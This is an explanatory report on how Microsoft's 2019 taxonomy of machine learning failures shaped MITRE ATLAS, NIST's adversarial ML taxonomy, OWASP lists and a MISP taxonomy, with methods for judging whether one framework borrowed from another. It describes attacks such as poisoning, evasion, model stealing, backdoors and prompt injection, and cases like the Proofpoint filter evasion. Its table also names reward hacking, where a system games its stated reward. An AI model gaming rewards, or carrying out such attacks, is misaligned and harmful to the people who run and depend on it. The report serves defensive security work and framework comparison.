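# How Microsoft's AI failure and threat concepts spread into MITRE, NIST and industry frameworks

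## Background: Microsoft's 2019 list of machine learning failures and the bodies that publish AI security frameworks

In November 2019, Microsoft and Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society published the failure mode taxonomy, a list of 17 ways in which machine learning systems go wrong. Eleven are intentional failures, which an adversary causes by trying to subvert the system. The other six are unintentional failures, in which the system produces a formally correct but unsafe outcome without an adversary's involvement.

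Three other bodies now publish widely used catalogues of attacks on AI systems: the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the software security foundation OWASP, and MITRE, which runs research centres for the US government. Many of their categories resemble Microsoft's, partly because Microsoft helped MITRE build its catalogue. But much of the vocabulary existed in academic research before 2019, so a shared term does not by itself show who took it from whom.

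### How attackers reach a machine learning system

A machine learning system is a program whose behaviour comes from data. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples. Developers then use the model on new inputs. An attacker can interfere at either stage. Adversarial machine learning (AML) is the study of attacks that exploit how a model learns or responds, and of defences against them.

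Poisoning happens mainly during training. The attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself so that the trained model misbehaves. In a January 2024 news release, NIST gave the example of someone slipping large amounts of inappropriate language into the conversation records used to train a chatbot, which then treats that language as ordinary speech and uses it with customers. Microsoft had already had this problem with Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned partly from its past conversations, including the tainted ones. A small share of malicious data can be enough. In one experiment on predicting doses of the anticoagulant warfarin, researchers added malicious samples at a rate of 8% and changed the dose by about 75% for half of the patients.

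In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a model in use, without changing the model, so that the model gives a wrong answer. For example, a few markings on a stop sign can lead a self-driving car to read it as a speed limit sign. The term in Microsoft's 2019 list is "perturbation attack", though Microsoft engineers noted in the same month that it was also called "evasion".

Other attacks extract information from a working model. By sending many queries and recording the replies, an attacker can build a copy of the model or learn about its training data. Researchers copied a credit-risk model on the commercial service BigML with 1,150 queries in under ten minutes. Other researchers started with a person's name and access to a face recognition model, and reconstructed the face well enough for online workers to pick the person out of a line-up with 95% accuracy. Security researchers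 call an attack black-box if the attacker can only query the model and watch its responses, and white-box if the attacker knows the algorithm or can read the model's source code.

Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and produce text in reply, brought a new kind of attack called prompt injection. In this attack, someone's input makes the model act in ways that the application's developer did not intend. The injection is indirect when the instructions are in content that the model reads, such as an email or a web page. The 2019 list has no entry called "prompt injection".

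### The 17 failures

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) rates each intentional failure in two ways. The first rating covers which of three standard security properties the attack compromises. Confidentiality, as the paper defines it, means that only authorised parties can access the data, algorithm and model. Integrity means that only they can modify the system, and availability means that they can get to it. The second rating covers whether the attacker violates the traditional technological notion of access, for example by breaking into a server. The six unintentional failures have no access rating, and the paper lists "safety of the system" as what each one compromises.

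| No. | Failure | Definition | Compromises | Violates access rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perturbation attack | An attacker alters a query to get the response he or she wants | Integrity | No |
| 2 | Poisoning attack | An attacker contaminates the training phase to change the model's later predictions | Integrity | No |
| 3 | Model inversion | An attacker recovers the private features behind a model through careful queries | Confidentiality | No |
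| 4 | Membership inference | An attacker works out whether a given record was in the training data | Confidentiality | No |
| 5 | Model stealing | An attacker recreates the model by querying it | Confidentiality | No |
| 6 | Reprogramming | An attacker uses a crafted query to turn the system to a task its creator did not intend | Integrity, availability | No |
| 7 | Adversarial example in the physical domain | An attacker brings a misleading input into the physical world, such as printed eyewear that fools face recognition | Integrity | No |
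| 8 | Malicious provider recovering training data | A provider of machine learning services queries a customer's model and recovers the customer's data | Confidentiality | Yes |
| 9 | Attacking the supply chain | An attacker tampers with a shared model that other people download | Integrity | Yes |
| 10 | Backdoor | A malicious provider supplies a model that misbehaves only when a secret trigger appears | Confidentiality, integrity | Yes |
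| 11 | Exploiting software dependencies | An attacker uses an ordinary software flaw, such as a buffer overflow, in code on which the system relies | All three | Yes |
| 12 | Reward hacking | A system that learns from rewards acts in unintended ways because the stated reward differs from the true one | Safety | – |
| 13 | Side effects | A system that learns from rewards disrupts its surroundings as it pursues its goal | Safety | – |
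| 14 | Distributional shifts | A system tested in one environment cannot adapt to changes in another | Safety | – |
| 15 | Natural adversarial examples | A system misreads an unaltered input that a search for hard cases turned up | Safety | – |
| 16 | Common corruption | A system cannot cope with everyday distortions such as tilted, zoomed or noisy images | Safety | – |
| 17 | Incomplete testing | Developers do not test the system in the realistic conditions in which it must work | Safety | – |

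Siva Kumar and colleagues number the unintentional failures 12 to 17 in the version on Microsoft's documentation site but restart at 1 in the PDF. A citation of "failure 3" can therefore mean either model inversion or distributional shifts.

In seven of the eleven attacks, the attacker breaks no access rule. They send a query or contribute data as a legitimate user would, and need no special privileges. "Failure Modes in Machine Learning" gives this as its main argument that such failures differ from ordinary hacking, and as its reason for including lawyers among its intended readers. The supply chain entry raises the questions of whether the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act could apply to a person who tampers with a shared model, and whether a developer who unknowingly used that model would owe customers damages.

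The table's ratings are rougher than they look. "Failure Modes in Machine Learning" marks the malicious provider "yes", but adds that the contract between provider and customer may mean there is no access problem. It lists poisoning only under integrity, although it describes indiscriminate poisoning as an attempt to make the system unavailable. It also counts a perturbation attack as a breach of integrity, even though nobody modifies the system. The definitions are therefore a better basis than the one-word labels for matching this list to another framework.

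Siva Kumar and colleagues illustrated their entries largely with published research, such as a 2016 paper on model stealing and a 2017 paper on membership inference, and did not present the attacks as their own discoveries. They also cited two earlier surveys of adversarial attacks and two earlier frameworks for accidental failures. They quoted their example of a side effect, a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box, from one of those frameworks, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). The contribution they claimed was putting intentional and unintentional failures together in one place.

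### What the list was for

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and Jeffrey Snover of Microsoft wrote the 2019 list with David O'Brien and Salome Viljoen of the Berkman Klein Center and Kendra Albert of Harvard Law School. By their count, more than 200 papers on adversarial attacks had appeared in two years, and practitioners could not keep up. They wanted to give software developers, security incident responders, lawyers and policymakers a common vocabulary.

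Microsoft had a first version of the list in 2018. It then worked with its own security and machine learning teams, and with 23 external partners, standards organisations and governments, to learn how each group would use the list. "Failure Modes in Machine Learning" calls this a usability study and reports that developers and lawyers tended to translate machine learning failures into familiar software attacks such as data theft. The paper doesn't describe the study's method or name the partners, so it leaves open whether staff at MITRE or NIST saw the list before it came out.

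The list was also meant for engineers to use in their daily work. According to the paper, Microsoft changed its Security Development Lifecycle, the security process its product teams follow, in light of the list. Two companion documents from November 2019 turned the categories into working tools.

*Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) is guidance on threat modelling, the practice of working out in advance how someone might attack a system. It is meant for security design reviews of products that contain machine learning or depend on it. Marshall and colleagues hoped it would let security engineers and data scientists talk to each other without having to learn each other's field. It opens with review questions such as "If your data is poisoned or tampered with, how would you know?" It then goes through the 11 intentional failures in the taxonomy's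 order, with defences, a severity rating and the nearest parallel in traditional security. For example, it rates targeted poisoning as critical and compares it to a compromised machine through which an intruder stays on a network. Membership inference has no severity rating because Marshall and colleagues considered it a matter for privacy staff.

The other companion is a supplement to Microsoft's existing bug bar, a table for rating the severity of reported vulnerabilities. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote it for the people who triage incoming reports, and Microsoft has since published a newer severity classification for AI. The supplement has nine rows, compared with the taxonomy's eleven intentional failures, because it merges the malicious provider with the backdoor and has no row for software dependencies. It leaves out accidental failures because it covers only behaviour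 that would lead to a security incident or a fix.

Neither companion document treated the six unintentional failures as separate categories, so security engineers received tools only for the half of the taxonomy about attackers. When Microsoft announced a matrix of attacks with MITRE in October 2020, it said the taxonomy was for engineers and policymakers, the threat modelling guidance for developers and the bug bar for incident responders.

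All three were described as "living documents", which makes them awkward to cite. Adam Shostack, a threat modelling specialist, raised this problem within weeks in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020). He welcomed Microsoft's work and wished that people would name and version such models so that others could discuss them more precisely. In its newer advice on AI, Microsoft still refers readers to the threat modelling guidance for generative AI applications that handle sensitive data. For AI agents that can use tools, it refers them to an OWASP document.

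### MITRE, NIST and OWASP

MITRE works with the US government and industry, partly through federally funded research and development centres, and publishes catalogues of attacker behaviour. The best known is ATT&CK, which covers attacks on computer networks and sorts them by tactic (the attacker's immediate aim) and technique (a way of achieving that aim). MITRE's *Updates* (2026) gives an October count of 15 tactics and 227 techniques for ATT&CK's enterprise section. MITRE (2023) modelled a second catalogue on ATT&CK for AI systems, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems (ATLAS). Both are reference works that describe what attackers do, and their use is voluntary.

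NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, publishes standards, guidelines and technical reports. Its report AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), names and classifies attacks on AI systems and describes defences. The report, also called the NIST AML taxonomy, states that its guidance is voluntary, sets no legal standard and does not have the force of law. It excludes flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy, so most of Microsoft's unintentional failures fall outside its scope.

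OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that began in December 2001 and publishes free, community-written material on software security. Its Top 10 lists, which are also voluntary, rank the risks that developers and security teams should deal with first. The order depends partly on practitioners' judgement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection heads the 2026 list for language model applications, though it would not make the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes the low count to teams working hard to stop these attacks, so that fewer successful ones reach public databases.

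Microsoft's list and the other frameworks are harder to compare because each uses a different kind of category. The same attack can be a failure in Microsoft's list, a technique in ATLAS, a class in NIST's taxonomy and part of a ranked risk in OWASP's list.

### Timeline, 2019 to 2026

- November 2019: Microsoft and the Berkman Klein Center published the failure mode taxonomy. Microsoft published the threat modelling guidance and the bug bar supplement.
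- October 2020: Microsoft and MITRE released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, with contributions from 11 other organisations.
- June 2021: MITRE issued the earliest ATLAS release listed in MITRE's *Updates* (2025).
- March 2023: Oprea and Vassilev (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, put out the first public draft of the NIST AML taxonomy.
- 2023: OWASP published its first Top 10 for language model applications. A second edition, for 2025, followed.
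- August 2023: A Microsoft author writing as anpaverd (2023), in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, announced the company's severity ratings for AI vulnerabilities.
- November 2023: MITRE and Microsoft added a focus on generative AI to ATLAS, according to Intelligence Community News' *MITRE and Microsoft team up to address generative AI risks* (2023).
- January 2024: NIST released the finished first edition of its taxonomy.
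- March 2025: NIST published the second edition, by Vassilev and colleagues.
- April 2025: Microsoft published a separate taxonomy of failures in AI agents, which are systems that plan and take actions with limited supervision.
- September 2025: MITRE added techniques against AI agents to ATLAS, developed with the security company Zenity.
- February 2026: Microsoft (2026) announced that it was expanding its Security Development Lifecycle to cover AI-specific concerns.
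- May 2026: Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, reported that ATLAS had moved to monthly releases. They thanked 16 companies for contributions, Microsoft among them.
- August 2026: OWASP published the third edition of its list for language model applications.
- September 2026: OWASP (2026) highlighted a new crosswalk, a resource that matches its guidance to other frameworks. The third edition of its list also has expanded mappings to NIST and ATLAS.
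- November 2026: NIST released a draft on attacks against agentic systems, with comments open until 18 December. Hamin (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, uses "SI systems" where the 2025 edition has "AI systems", and NIST (2026) spells out SI as "Super Intelligence".

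## How to tell whether a framework borrowed a concept

Two AI security frameworks can list the same attack because one borrowed it from the other or because both drew on the same research. Six checks help tell these cases apart. They work best on one concept at a time, since a framework may take one category from Microsoft and another from an academic survey.

### Dates, authors and citations

The easiest thing to check is which text came first. If a framework appeared before November 2019, its compilers can't have taken a concept from the published failure mode taxonomy, and any borrowing may have gone the other way. They could still have borrowed from a draft, though, because people outside Microsoft saw drafts before publication. A later date makes borrowing possible but doesn't prove it. A web page dated 2019 can also contain wording that Microsoft added years later, perhaps after reading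 the framework being compared, so an archived copy or a dated change history is better evidence than the date at the top of the page.

A reader can also check whether the same people worked on both texts. If they did, they knew the earlier one. The 2020 Threat Matrix passes this test because Microsoft and MITRE made it together. But people who work on both texts also bring in what they learned elsewhere, and a joint text rarely records who contributed which entry. In its account of the launch, MITRE praised academic research on specific vulnerabilities and said the matrix would help analysts think about them together. An entry in the matrix could therefore have come from Microsoft's list, MITRE's own work or a research paper.

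A citation proves that a framework's compilers knew of the earlier text, and in a good one they also explain how they used it. Marshall and colleagues do this well in their bug bar supplement, where they state that they organised the guidance around the failure mode taxonomy and give its title and all five authors. Many citations are much weaker evidence of borrowing. In NIST's 2025 taxonomy, for example, Vassilev and colleagues cite a paper by Microsoft staff only for the remark that poisoning has gained attention in industry. A missing citation is only weak evidence against borrowing, especially in ranked lists and guidance documents, which often have few references.

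### Wording, common sources and unusual features

Matching definitions are stronger evidence than matching names. If two texts share a long run of words that appears nowhere earlier, someone almost certainly copied. Short matching definitions are weaker evidence because two writers can independently use similar words to describe an attacker tampering with training data. Comparing definitions can also miss real borrowing if a compiler has rewritten them.

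The order of the entries can also help. Eleven attacks can be listed in 39,916,800 different orders, so two complete lists would almost never match by chance. But compilers don't order their lists at random. Many start with the best-known attacks or follow the stages of building a model, and two such lists can look alike even if their compilers had no contact.

The same caution applies to a framework's overall layout. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the taxonomy of the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a public collection of weaknesses in AI systems. The taxonomy's domains are security, ethics and performance, so it covers both attacks and accidental failures, as Microsoft's list does. That resemblance is poor evidence of borrowing, because anyone cataloguing everything that goes wrong with AI will need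 to include both.

Before counting a matching term as borrowed, a reader should check whether both frameworks took it independently from an earlier work. The research papers in the footnotes of Microsoft's list are a good place to start. If the other framework cites the same paper, that paper alone could explain the match. Its compilers might still have used Microsoft's list, since people sometimes find a paper through a survey and then cite only the paper.

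The last check is whether the second text repeats an unusual feature of the first, such as a rare category, an odd grouping, an invented name or a mistake. Mistakes are particularly good evidence because two people working independently from the same research have little reason to make the same one. However, a shared feature doesn't show whether the borrowing was direct. A company may have copied one of Microsoft's categories from an intermediate text without ever seeing Microsoft's list.

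### Why "reprogramming" is better evidence than "poisoning"

Poisoning was a standard topic long before Microsoft's list. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the first known poisoning attack dates from 2006 and targeted software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Anyone compiling a list of attacks on machine learning in 2020 would probably have included poisoning even without Microsoft's list.

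Reprogramming, which uses a crafted query to make a model do a different task, is much rarer. Siva Kumar and colleagues took the idea from a 2018 paper by Gamaleldin Elsayed, Ian Goodfellow and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, which made an image classifier count squares. They also repeated the paper's hypothetical example of an attacker using a photo service's classifier to solve image CAPTCHAs. Someone compiling a list of attacks could easily leave reprogramming out, so its presence in a later list needs more explanation.

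The strength of a feature as evidence of borrowing depends on how likely it would be to appear if the compilers had borrowed the concept, divided by how likely it would be to appear if they had not. Multiplying the odds of borrowing before considering the feature by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose, for illustration, that every borrower would keep poisoning and that 95% of independent compilers would include it too. The ratio is 1 divided by 0.95, or about 1.05, so a reader who began with even odds would raise the probability of borrowing from 50% to 51%. Now suppose that half of borrowers would keep reprogramming, but only 5% of independent compilers would include it. The ratio is 10, and the probability rises from 50% to 91%.

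If reprogramming is missing, the probability of borrowing in this example falls only to about 34%, because half of the borrowers would have dropped it anyway. NIST's 2025 index of attacks has no entry for reprogramming, but that alone does not settle whether NIST used Microsoft's list for something else.

Microsoft and another framework can share even a rare category because both took it from the same earlier work. If a framework lists reprogramming and cites Elsayed's paper, its compilers may have taken the category from that paper rather than from Microsoft. The case for borrowing is much stronger if the framework also has some of Microsoft's other unusual entries, such as a separate category for a malicious provider that recovers a customer's training data. Each match adds to the evidence, unless they could all have come from one earlier survey.

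### The four verdicts

No single check is enough for every case, so the results have to be weighed together. The sections that follow use four verdicts.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Documented borrowing | The compilers acknowledge that they took the concept from Microsoft, in the text itself or in a record of how they made it, and the content agrees |
| Probable borrowing | Nobody acknowledges it, but the framework is later, its compilers could have seen Microsoft's text, and the two share something that earlier work does not explain |
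| Common source | Earlier work explains why both texts have the concept, and nothing distinctive points to Microsoft |
| No trace | The framework lacks the concept, or has only a loose resemblance with no citation or distinctive match |

"Documented borrowing" requires an acknowledgement of the particular concept, not just a citation to some other Microsoft paper. "Probable borrowing" is a judgement, and a newly found earlier source could change it to "common source". "No trace" means only that no evidence of borrowing was found, so the compilers may still have read Microsoft's list.

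### Membership inference: a common source

Microsoft's list and NIST's taxonomy both use the name "membership inference" and define it similarly. Siva Kumar and colleagues refer to "a given data record", and Vassilev and colleagues refer to "a particular record or data sample". Someone who compared only these two texts might conclude that NIST had borrowed from Microsoft.

Both cite an earlier paper, *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016), which posed the problem in almost the same words: given a record and black-box access to a model, determine whether the record was in the training dataset. The attack works because a model tends to respond differently to examples from its training data. Shokri and colleagues trained a second model to recognise that difference, and tested the method on models they had built with commercial services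 from Google and Amazon. One of their datasets came from hospital discharge records, where a person's inclusion alone can reveal something private. The paper first appeared in October 2016 and was published at a conference in 2017, so citations give either year.

The shared term and the similar definitions therefore say nothing about whether NIST borrowed from Microsoft. The verdict is common source.

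Vassilev and colleagues trace membership inference back past Shokri's paper to work by Homer and colleagues on genomic data, where the name was "tracing attacks". Microsoft's list doesn't mention that work, so NIST must have found it elsewhere. The idea is older than its present name, so a search for "membership inference" would miss its beginnings.

The other detail is an apparent mistake. As an example of membership inference, Siva Kumar and colleagues say that researchers predicted a patient's main medical procedure from attributes such as age and hospital. That isn't membership inference as Shokri and colleagues define it, because it doesn't reveal whether the patient's record was in the training data. If NIST's section on the attack had the same example, that would be a reason to suspect borrowing, but Vassilev and colleagues instead use a study of people with a rare disease, where knowing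 that someone took part reveals a diagnosis.

### The MISP taxonomy: documented borrowing

MISP is an open-source platform that organisations use to share information about cyber threats. It comes with a public directory of taxonomies, which are sets of labels for sorting that information. Dulaunoy and Iklody (2025) explain in *MISP taxonomy format* that analysts use these taxonomies to classify security events, threats, suspicious activities and indicators (technical signs of an attack). Both work at CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre.

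Each label is a machine tag with three parts: the name of the taxonomy, a group within it and a value. A record about reward hacking, for example, could carry this tag:

`failure-mode-in-machine-learning:unintended-failures-summary="12-reward-hacking"`

Alexandre Dulaunoy (2019) added Microsoft's list to the directory on 11 December 2019, about a month after it came out. Security specialists were already reading the list, and on 10 December commenters on the widely read blog Schneier on Security (2019) were debating intentional and unintentional failures.

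MISP's *Changelog* names Dulaunoy as the contributor and cites Microsoft's web page as the reference. That acknowledgement is enough to classify the concept as a documented borrowing.

Dulaunoy kept all 17 of Microsoft's failures, the division into intentional and unintentional, and most of the short descriptions word for word. He turned the column on access rules into a sentence at the end of each attack's description. He also kept an error in Microsoft's entry for model inversion, which says the attacker recovers secret features "by through careful queries". His numbering of the unintentional failures matches the website rather than the PDF, so he seems to have worked from the web version, which he also linked.

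MISP's copy of the list introduced two mistakes. The entry for adversarial examples in the physical domain has the description that belongs to reprogramming, and the tag for software dependencies begins with 10 instead of 11. A document that repeats these mistakes probably got the list through MISP.

Dulaunoy left out the confidentiality, integrity and availability ratings, the research examples and the authors' names. The link is the only credit to Microsoft in the file, so an analyst who sees just a tag on a record may not realise where the category came from.

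There is no known public record of anyone using the taxonomy to label an incident. Its listing in the directory shows only that it is available. Krawczyk and colleagues reviewed sources that could support AI threat intelligence. They covered AVID, ATLAS, OWASP's guide and the AI Incident Database, but did not list MISP's version of Microsoft's taxonomy. This is weak evidence that the taxonomy is unused, since organisations often share MISP records within closed groups.

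MISP also gives analysts a copy of ATLAS, in a file that lists MITRE as the author and links to MITRE's data. An ATLAS label on a MISP record therefore came from MITRE's catalogue. The label doesn't show whether Microsoft was behind the underlying concept, which depends on how MITRE and its partners built the catalogue.

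## From the 2020 Threat Matrix to MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS began as the Threat Matrix, a chart of attacks on machine learning systems. Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organisations released it on 22 October 2020. Microsoft staff helped write it, so its compilers knew Microsoft's ideas. It is harder to work out which parts of the matrix came from Microsoft and which of those are still in ATLAS.

### Who wrote the matrix

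MITRE named the other organisations as Bosch, IBM, NVIDIA, Airbus, Deep Instinct, Two Six Labs, PricewaterhouseCoopers, the University of Toronto, Cardiff University, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning.

The project's public files include two different lists of individual contributors. MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2020), a readme file from six days before the release, lists 21 people from Microsoft and 4 from MITRE. MITRE's *Contributors* lists 13 from Microsoft and 5 from MITRE. Both include the same 18 people from ten other organisations, and nobody from PricewaterhouseCoopers. Microsoft's share of the names is 49% on the first list and 36% on the second. Neither list gives a reason for the difference or shows who wrote which entry.

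Siva Kumar and Snover are on both lists. They had written the 2019 failure mode taxonomy with three people at Harvard, none of whom is on either list. Other contributors knew the field independently of the taxonomy. Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto, for example, had been publishing research on attacks against machine learning for years.

Blake Strom is listed under Microsoft, but he had previously led ATT&CK at MITRE, so the idea of using ATT&CK's layout could have come from either organization.

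### Why the matrix looks like ATT&CK

Microsoft meant the matrix for security analysts, who watch an organisation's systems for intrusions and respond to them. It had surveyed 28 organisations and found that 25 lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Analysts in particular tended to think of attacks on such systems as a problem for the future. Microsoft chose ATT&CK's layout so that analysts would not have to learn a new framework. Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* cites an October 2020 survey by the University of California, Berkeley and the security company McAfee, which found that over 80% of companies were already using ATT&CK.

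As in ATT&CK, each column of the matrix is a tactic and the entries below it are techniques. MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* (2020), a draft dated 16 October, explains that, unlike in ATT&CK, the tactics refer to the machine learning part of a network, so "persistence" means keeping a foothold in that part. Techniques in orange are specific to machine learning, while those in white, such as phishing, come directly from ATT&CK and apply to any system.

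Microsoft and MITRE said they had vetted the attacks in the matrix as effective against production systems. Mikel Rodriguez, who directed MITRE's AI research centre, favoured working with real threats because, he said, people who try to imagine every possible vulnerability never get anywhere. Microsoft's 2019 list did not require attacks to work against production systems, and it included some known only from research.

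However, neither organisation published its tests, and the draft was unfinished. Six entries had only the word "stub" in place of a definition. The entry for defacement repeated the definition of an evasion attack word for word, apparently by mistake. If another document repeats that mistake, its author very probably copied from the matrix.

The draft offered no firm advice on defences, though its writers were considering some for later versions. One was rounding the confidence scores a model returns, which gives less information to someone trying to copy the model. The writers also did not rank the risks. In MITRE's interview about the launch, its chief futurist, Charles Clancy, said that people often overstated the risks of AI and that attackers of critical infrastructure did not usually target AI first. Microsoft was more urgent in its announcement, saying that attacks on commercial machine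 learning systems had increased notably over four years.

### Two lessons that Microsoft contributed

Microsoft said in its announcement that two findings from its own experience went into the matrix. The first is that attackers who steal a model usually want to use it for evasion. The second is that they combine attacks on the model with ordinary techniques such as phishing and lateral movement (going from one compromised machine to others).

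A stolen copy helps with evasion because the attacker can test altered inputs on it in private. Inputs that fool the copy often fool the original, so the attacker only needs to send the ones that worked. MITRE's *Case Studies Page* (2020), which accompanied the matrix, describes how researchers did this to the email security company Proofpoint. Proofpoint's system put its scores in email headers. The researchers collected those scores, trained a copy of the model on them, and searched the copy for ways to get a better score. They used what they found to write malicious emails that got past the real system.

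Researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers reported that attack in 2019. Pearce appears under Microsoft in the longer contributor list, so some of what Microsoft called its own experience may have come from work its staff did elsewhere.

The finding about model stealing changed how the matrix treated the attack. The 2019 list classes it as a single breach of confidentiality. The draft matrix puts it under both Reconnaissance, where it prepares for a later attack, and Exfiltration, where the attacker takes something valuable. The matrix also lists stolen intellectual property under Impact. It thus covers attackers who only want the model, even though Microsoft said in its announcement that stealing was not the attacker's end goal.

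The white techniques reflect the finding about ordinary intrusion. The draft reports that some attackers use only traditional techniques, some use only adversarial machine learning, and some combine the two. It presents this as something "we" found and does not credit Microsoft alone. Microsoft's announcement is therefore the only evidence that the two lessons came from Microsoft. But the announcement is an acknowledgement by one of the compilers, and the matrix is consistent with it, so both lessons count as documented borrowing.

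### Where the 11 intentional failures went

The draft has seven tactics: Reconnaissance (learning about the model), Initial Access (getting in), Execution (running malicious code), Persistence (staying in), Defense Evasion (avoiding detection or fooling the model), Exfiltration (taking out data or the model) and Impact (doing damage). TechTalks' *The security threat of adversarial machine learning is real* (2020), published four days after the release, calls one column "model evasion", so the team may have renamed Defense Evasion just before the release.

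The crosswalk below matches each intentional failure to the draft and to the July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026). The matches are based on the definitions, since neither document includes a crosswalk to Microsoft's list. Codes beginning with AML are MITRE's identifiers.

| 2019 failure | Threat Matrix draft, October 2020 | What changed in 2020 | Closest match in ATLAS, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
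| 1. Perturbation attack | Evasion Attack (Defense Evasion); ML Model Integrity Attacks (Impact) | Renamed and split | Evade AI Model (AML.T0015); Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043) |
| 2. Poisoning attack | Data Poisoning; Model Poisoning (both Defense Evasion) | Split | Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020); Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) |
| 3. Model inversion | ML Model Inversion (Exfiltration) | Kept | Exfiltration via AI Inference API (AML.T0024) |
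| 4. Membership inference | Membership Inference Attack (Exfiltration) | Kept | Exfiltration via AI Inference API (AML.T0024) |
| 5. Model stealing | ML Model Stealing (Reconnaissance and Exfiltration); Stolen Intellectual Property (Impact) | Split | Train Proxy via Replication (AML.T0005.001); Exfiltration via AI Inference API (AML.T0024) |
| 6. Reprogramming | None | Dropped | No 2020 entry to trace |
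| 7. Adversarial example in the physical domain | Exploit Physical Environment (Reconnaissance) | Renamed, without a definition | Physical Countermeasures (AML.T0008.003), with Evade AI Model |
| 8. Malicious provider recovering training data | None; Trusted Relationship (Initial Access) is the nearest | Dropped | No 2020 entry to trace |
| 9. Attacking the supply chain | Pre-Trained ML Model with Backdoor (Initial Access); ML Models from Compromised Sources (Execution) | Renamed and split | AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010) |
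| 10. Backdoor | Pre-Trained ML Model with Backdoor (Initial Access); Model Poisoning (Defense Evasion) | Split | Manipulate AI Model (AML.T0018) |
| 11. Exploiting software dependencies | Exploit Open CVEs in Package (Impact) | Renamed | AI Software (AML.T0010.001) |

A CVE, in the last row, is a publicly catalogued software flaw.

Nine of the eleven failures in the 2019 list have a counterpart in the draft. This is weak evidence that the draft drew on the list, because most of the nine were standard research topics. Siva Kumar, Snover and the rest of the team would have known about membership inference, for example, without the list. The draft does not cite the list, and Microsoft's announcement presents it as a separate resource. The overlap on inversion, membership inference, stealing, poisoning and evasion is best explained by a common source in earlier research.

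The matrix shows no trace of reprogramming or the malicious provider. Both categories are unusual, so their presence would have been good evidence of borrowing. The team left them out even though two of the people who had listed them in 2019 worked on the matrix. The vetting rule could explain the omission of reprogramming, since Microsoft's example of an attacker solving CAPTCHAs with a photo service was hypothetical. Trusted Relationship, an ATT&CK technique, covers an attacker who gets in through a supplier, but not a supplier that queries its own customer's model.

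The draft matrix is also less specific about the physical environment, which is one of its six stubs. In their threat modelling guidance, Marshall and colleagues had told Microsoft's reviewers to treat any scenario that could physically or psychologically harm users as catastrophic.

Some matches lose part of the original meaning. For example, Microsoft's 2019 backdoor category covers backdoors planted by a malicious provider, while the matrix covers backdoors planted by anyone, including by poisoning public data. Findings filed under the 2019 category fit the ATLAS technique, but findings filed under the ATLAS technique don't all fit the 2019 category.

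The matrix also contains much that the 2019 list does not. For example, its Reconnaissance column has techniques for finding out what kind of model an organisation uses and which categories the model can recognise. These techniques do no damage on their own, so they would not belong in a list of failures.

### Why the accidental failures had no column

A tactic is something an attacker is trying to do. When a robot knocks over a vase while crossing a room, or a model fails in conditions its developers never tested, there is no attacker and therefore no tactic, so none of the six unintentional failures could go into the matrix without being redefined.

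This did happen to one of them, "Common Corruption", which the draft gives as an example of an evasion attack, alongside adversarial examples and "happy strings" (pieces of text that make a malicious file look harmless). Microsoft's list uses the term for everyday distortions that nobody intends, whereas in the matrix an attacker produces the distortion on purpose. The shared name could have come from the 2019 list, but Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich had already used it in research on image recognition, so the verdict is common source.

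ATLAS also covers only deliberate attacks, since MITRE defines it as a knowledge base of adversary tactics and techniques. To translate a finding into ATLAS, a reader therefore has to know whether anyone caused the failure deliberately. Twitter users worked together to corrupt Microsoft's chatbot Tay, so the incident counts as poisoning. If Tay had picked up the same language from people who meant no harm, it could have caused similar offence, but ATLAS would have no technique for the failure.

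### The original case studies

Seven case studies accompanied the matrix. Three came from red teams, groups that attack systems with the owner's permission in order to find weaknesses.

| Case | What happened | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI | A configuration error let an outsider register for the face recognition company's private code repository, which held login details and keys to stored video | Mossab Hussein |
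| GPT-2 | Researchers rebuilt OpenAI's language model from public information before OpenAI had released the full version | Vanya Cohen, Aaron Gokaslan and two others |
| Proofpoint | Researchers copied an email filter and used the copy to evade the original | Will Pearce and Nick Landers |
| Tay | Twitter users poisoned the data from which the chatbot learned, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours | Nobody named |
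| Azure service | A red team disrupted an internal Microsoft cloud service with altered inputs | Microsoft |
| Edge AI | A red team fooled a new Microsoft product for running AI on local devices, using image changes too small for people to see | Microsoft |
| Face identification | A red team fooled a commercial service with a specially designed physical patch | MITRE |

Microsoft reported two of these cases and owned the product in a third. Those three make up most of the original examples of attacks on a named company's own AI model, so Microsoft influenced the examples more than it influenced the names of the techniques. The Azure and Edge AI cases count as documented borrowing.

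The cases vary in how well they document attacks on production systems. MITRE's page gives no public source for the three red team exercises, so outsiders cannot check them. The Azure service was internal, although MITRE asked later contributors to submit only attacks on commercial systems in production. The GPT-2 researchers did not attack a working system. The Clearview case involved no adversarial machine learning, and MITRE uses it to make the point that protecting a model starts with ordinary security.

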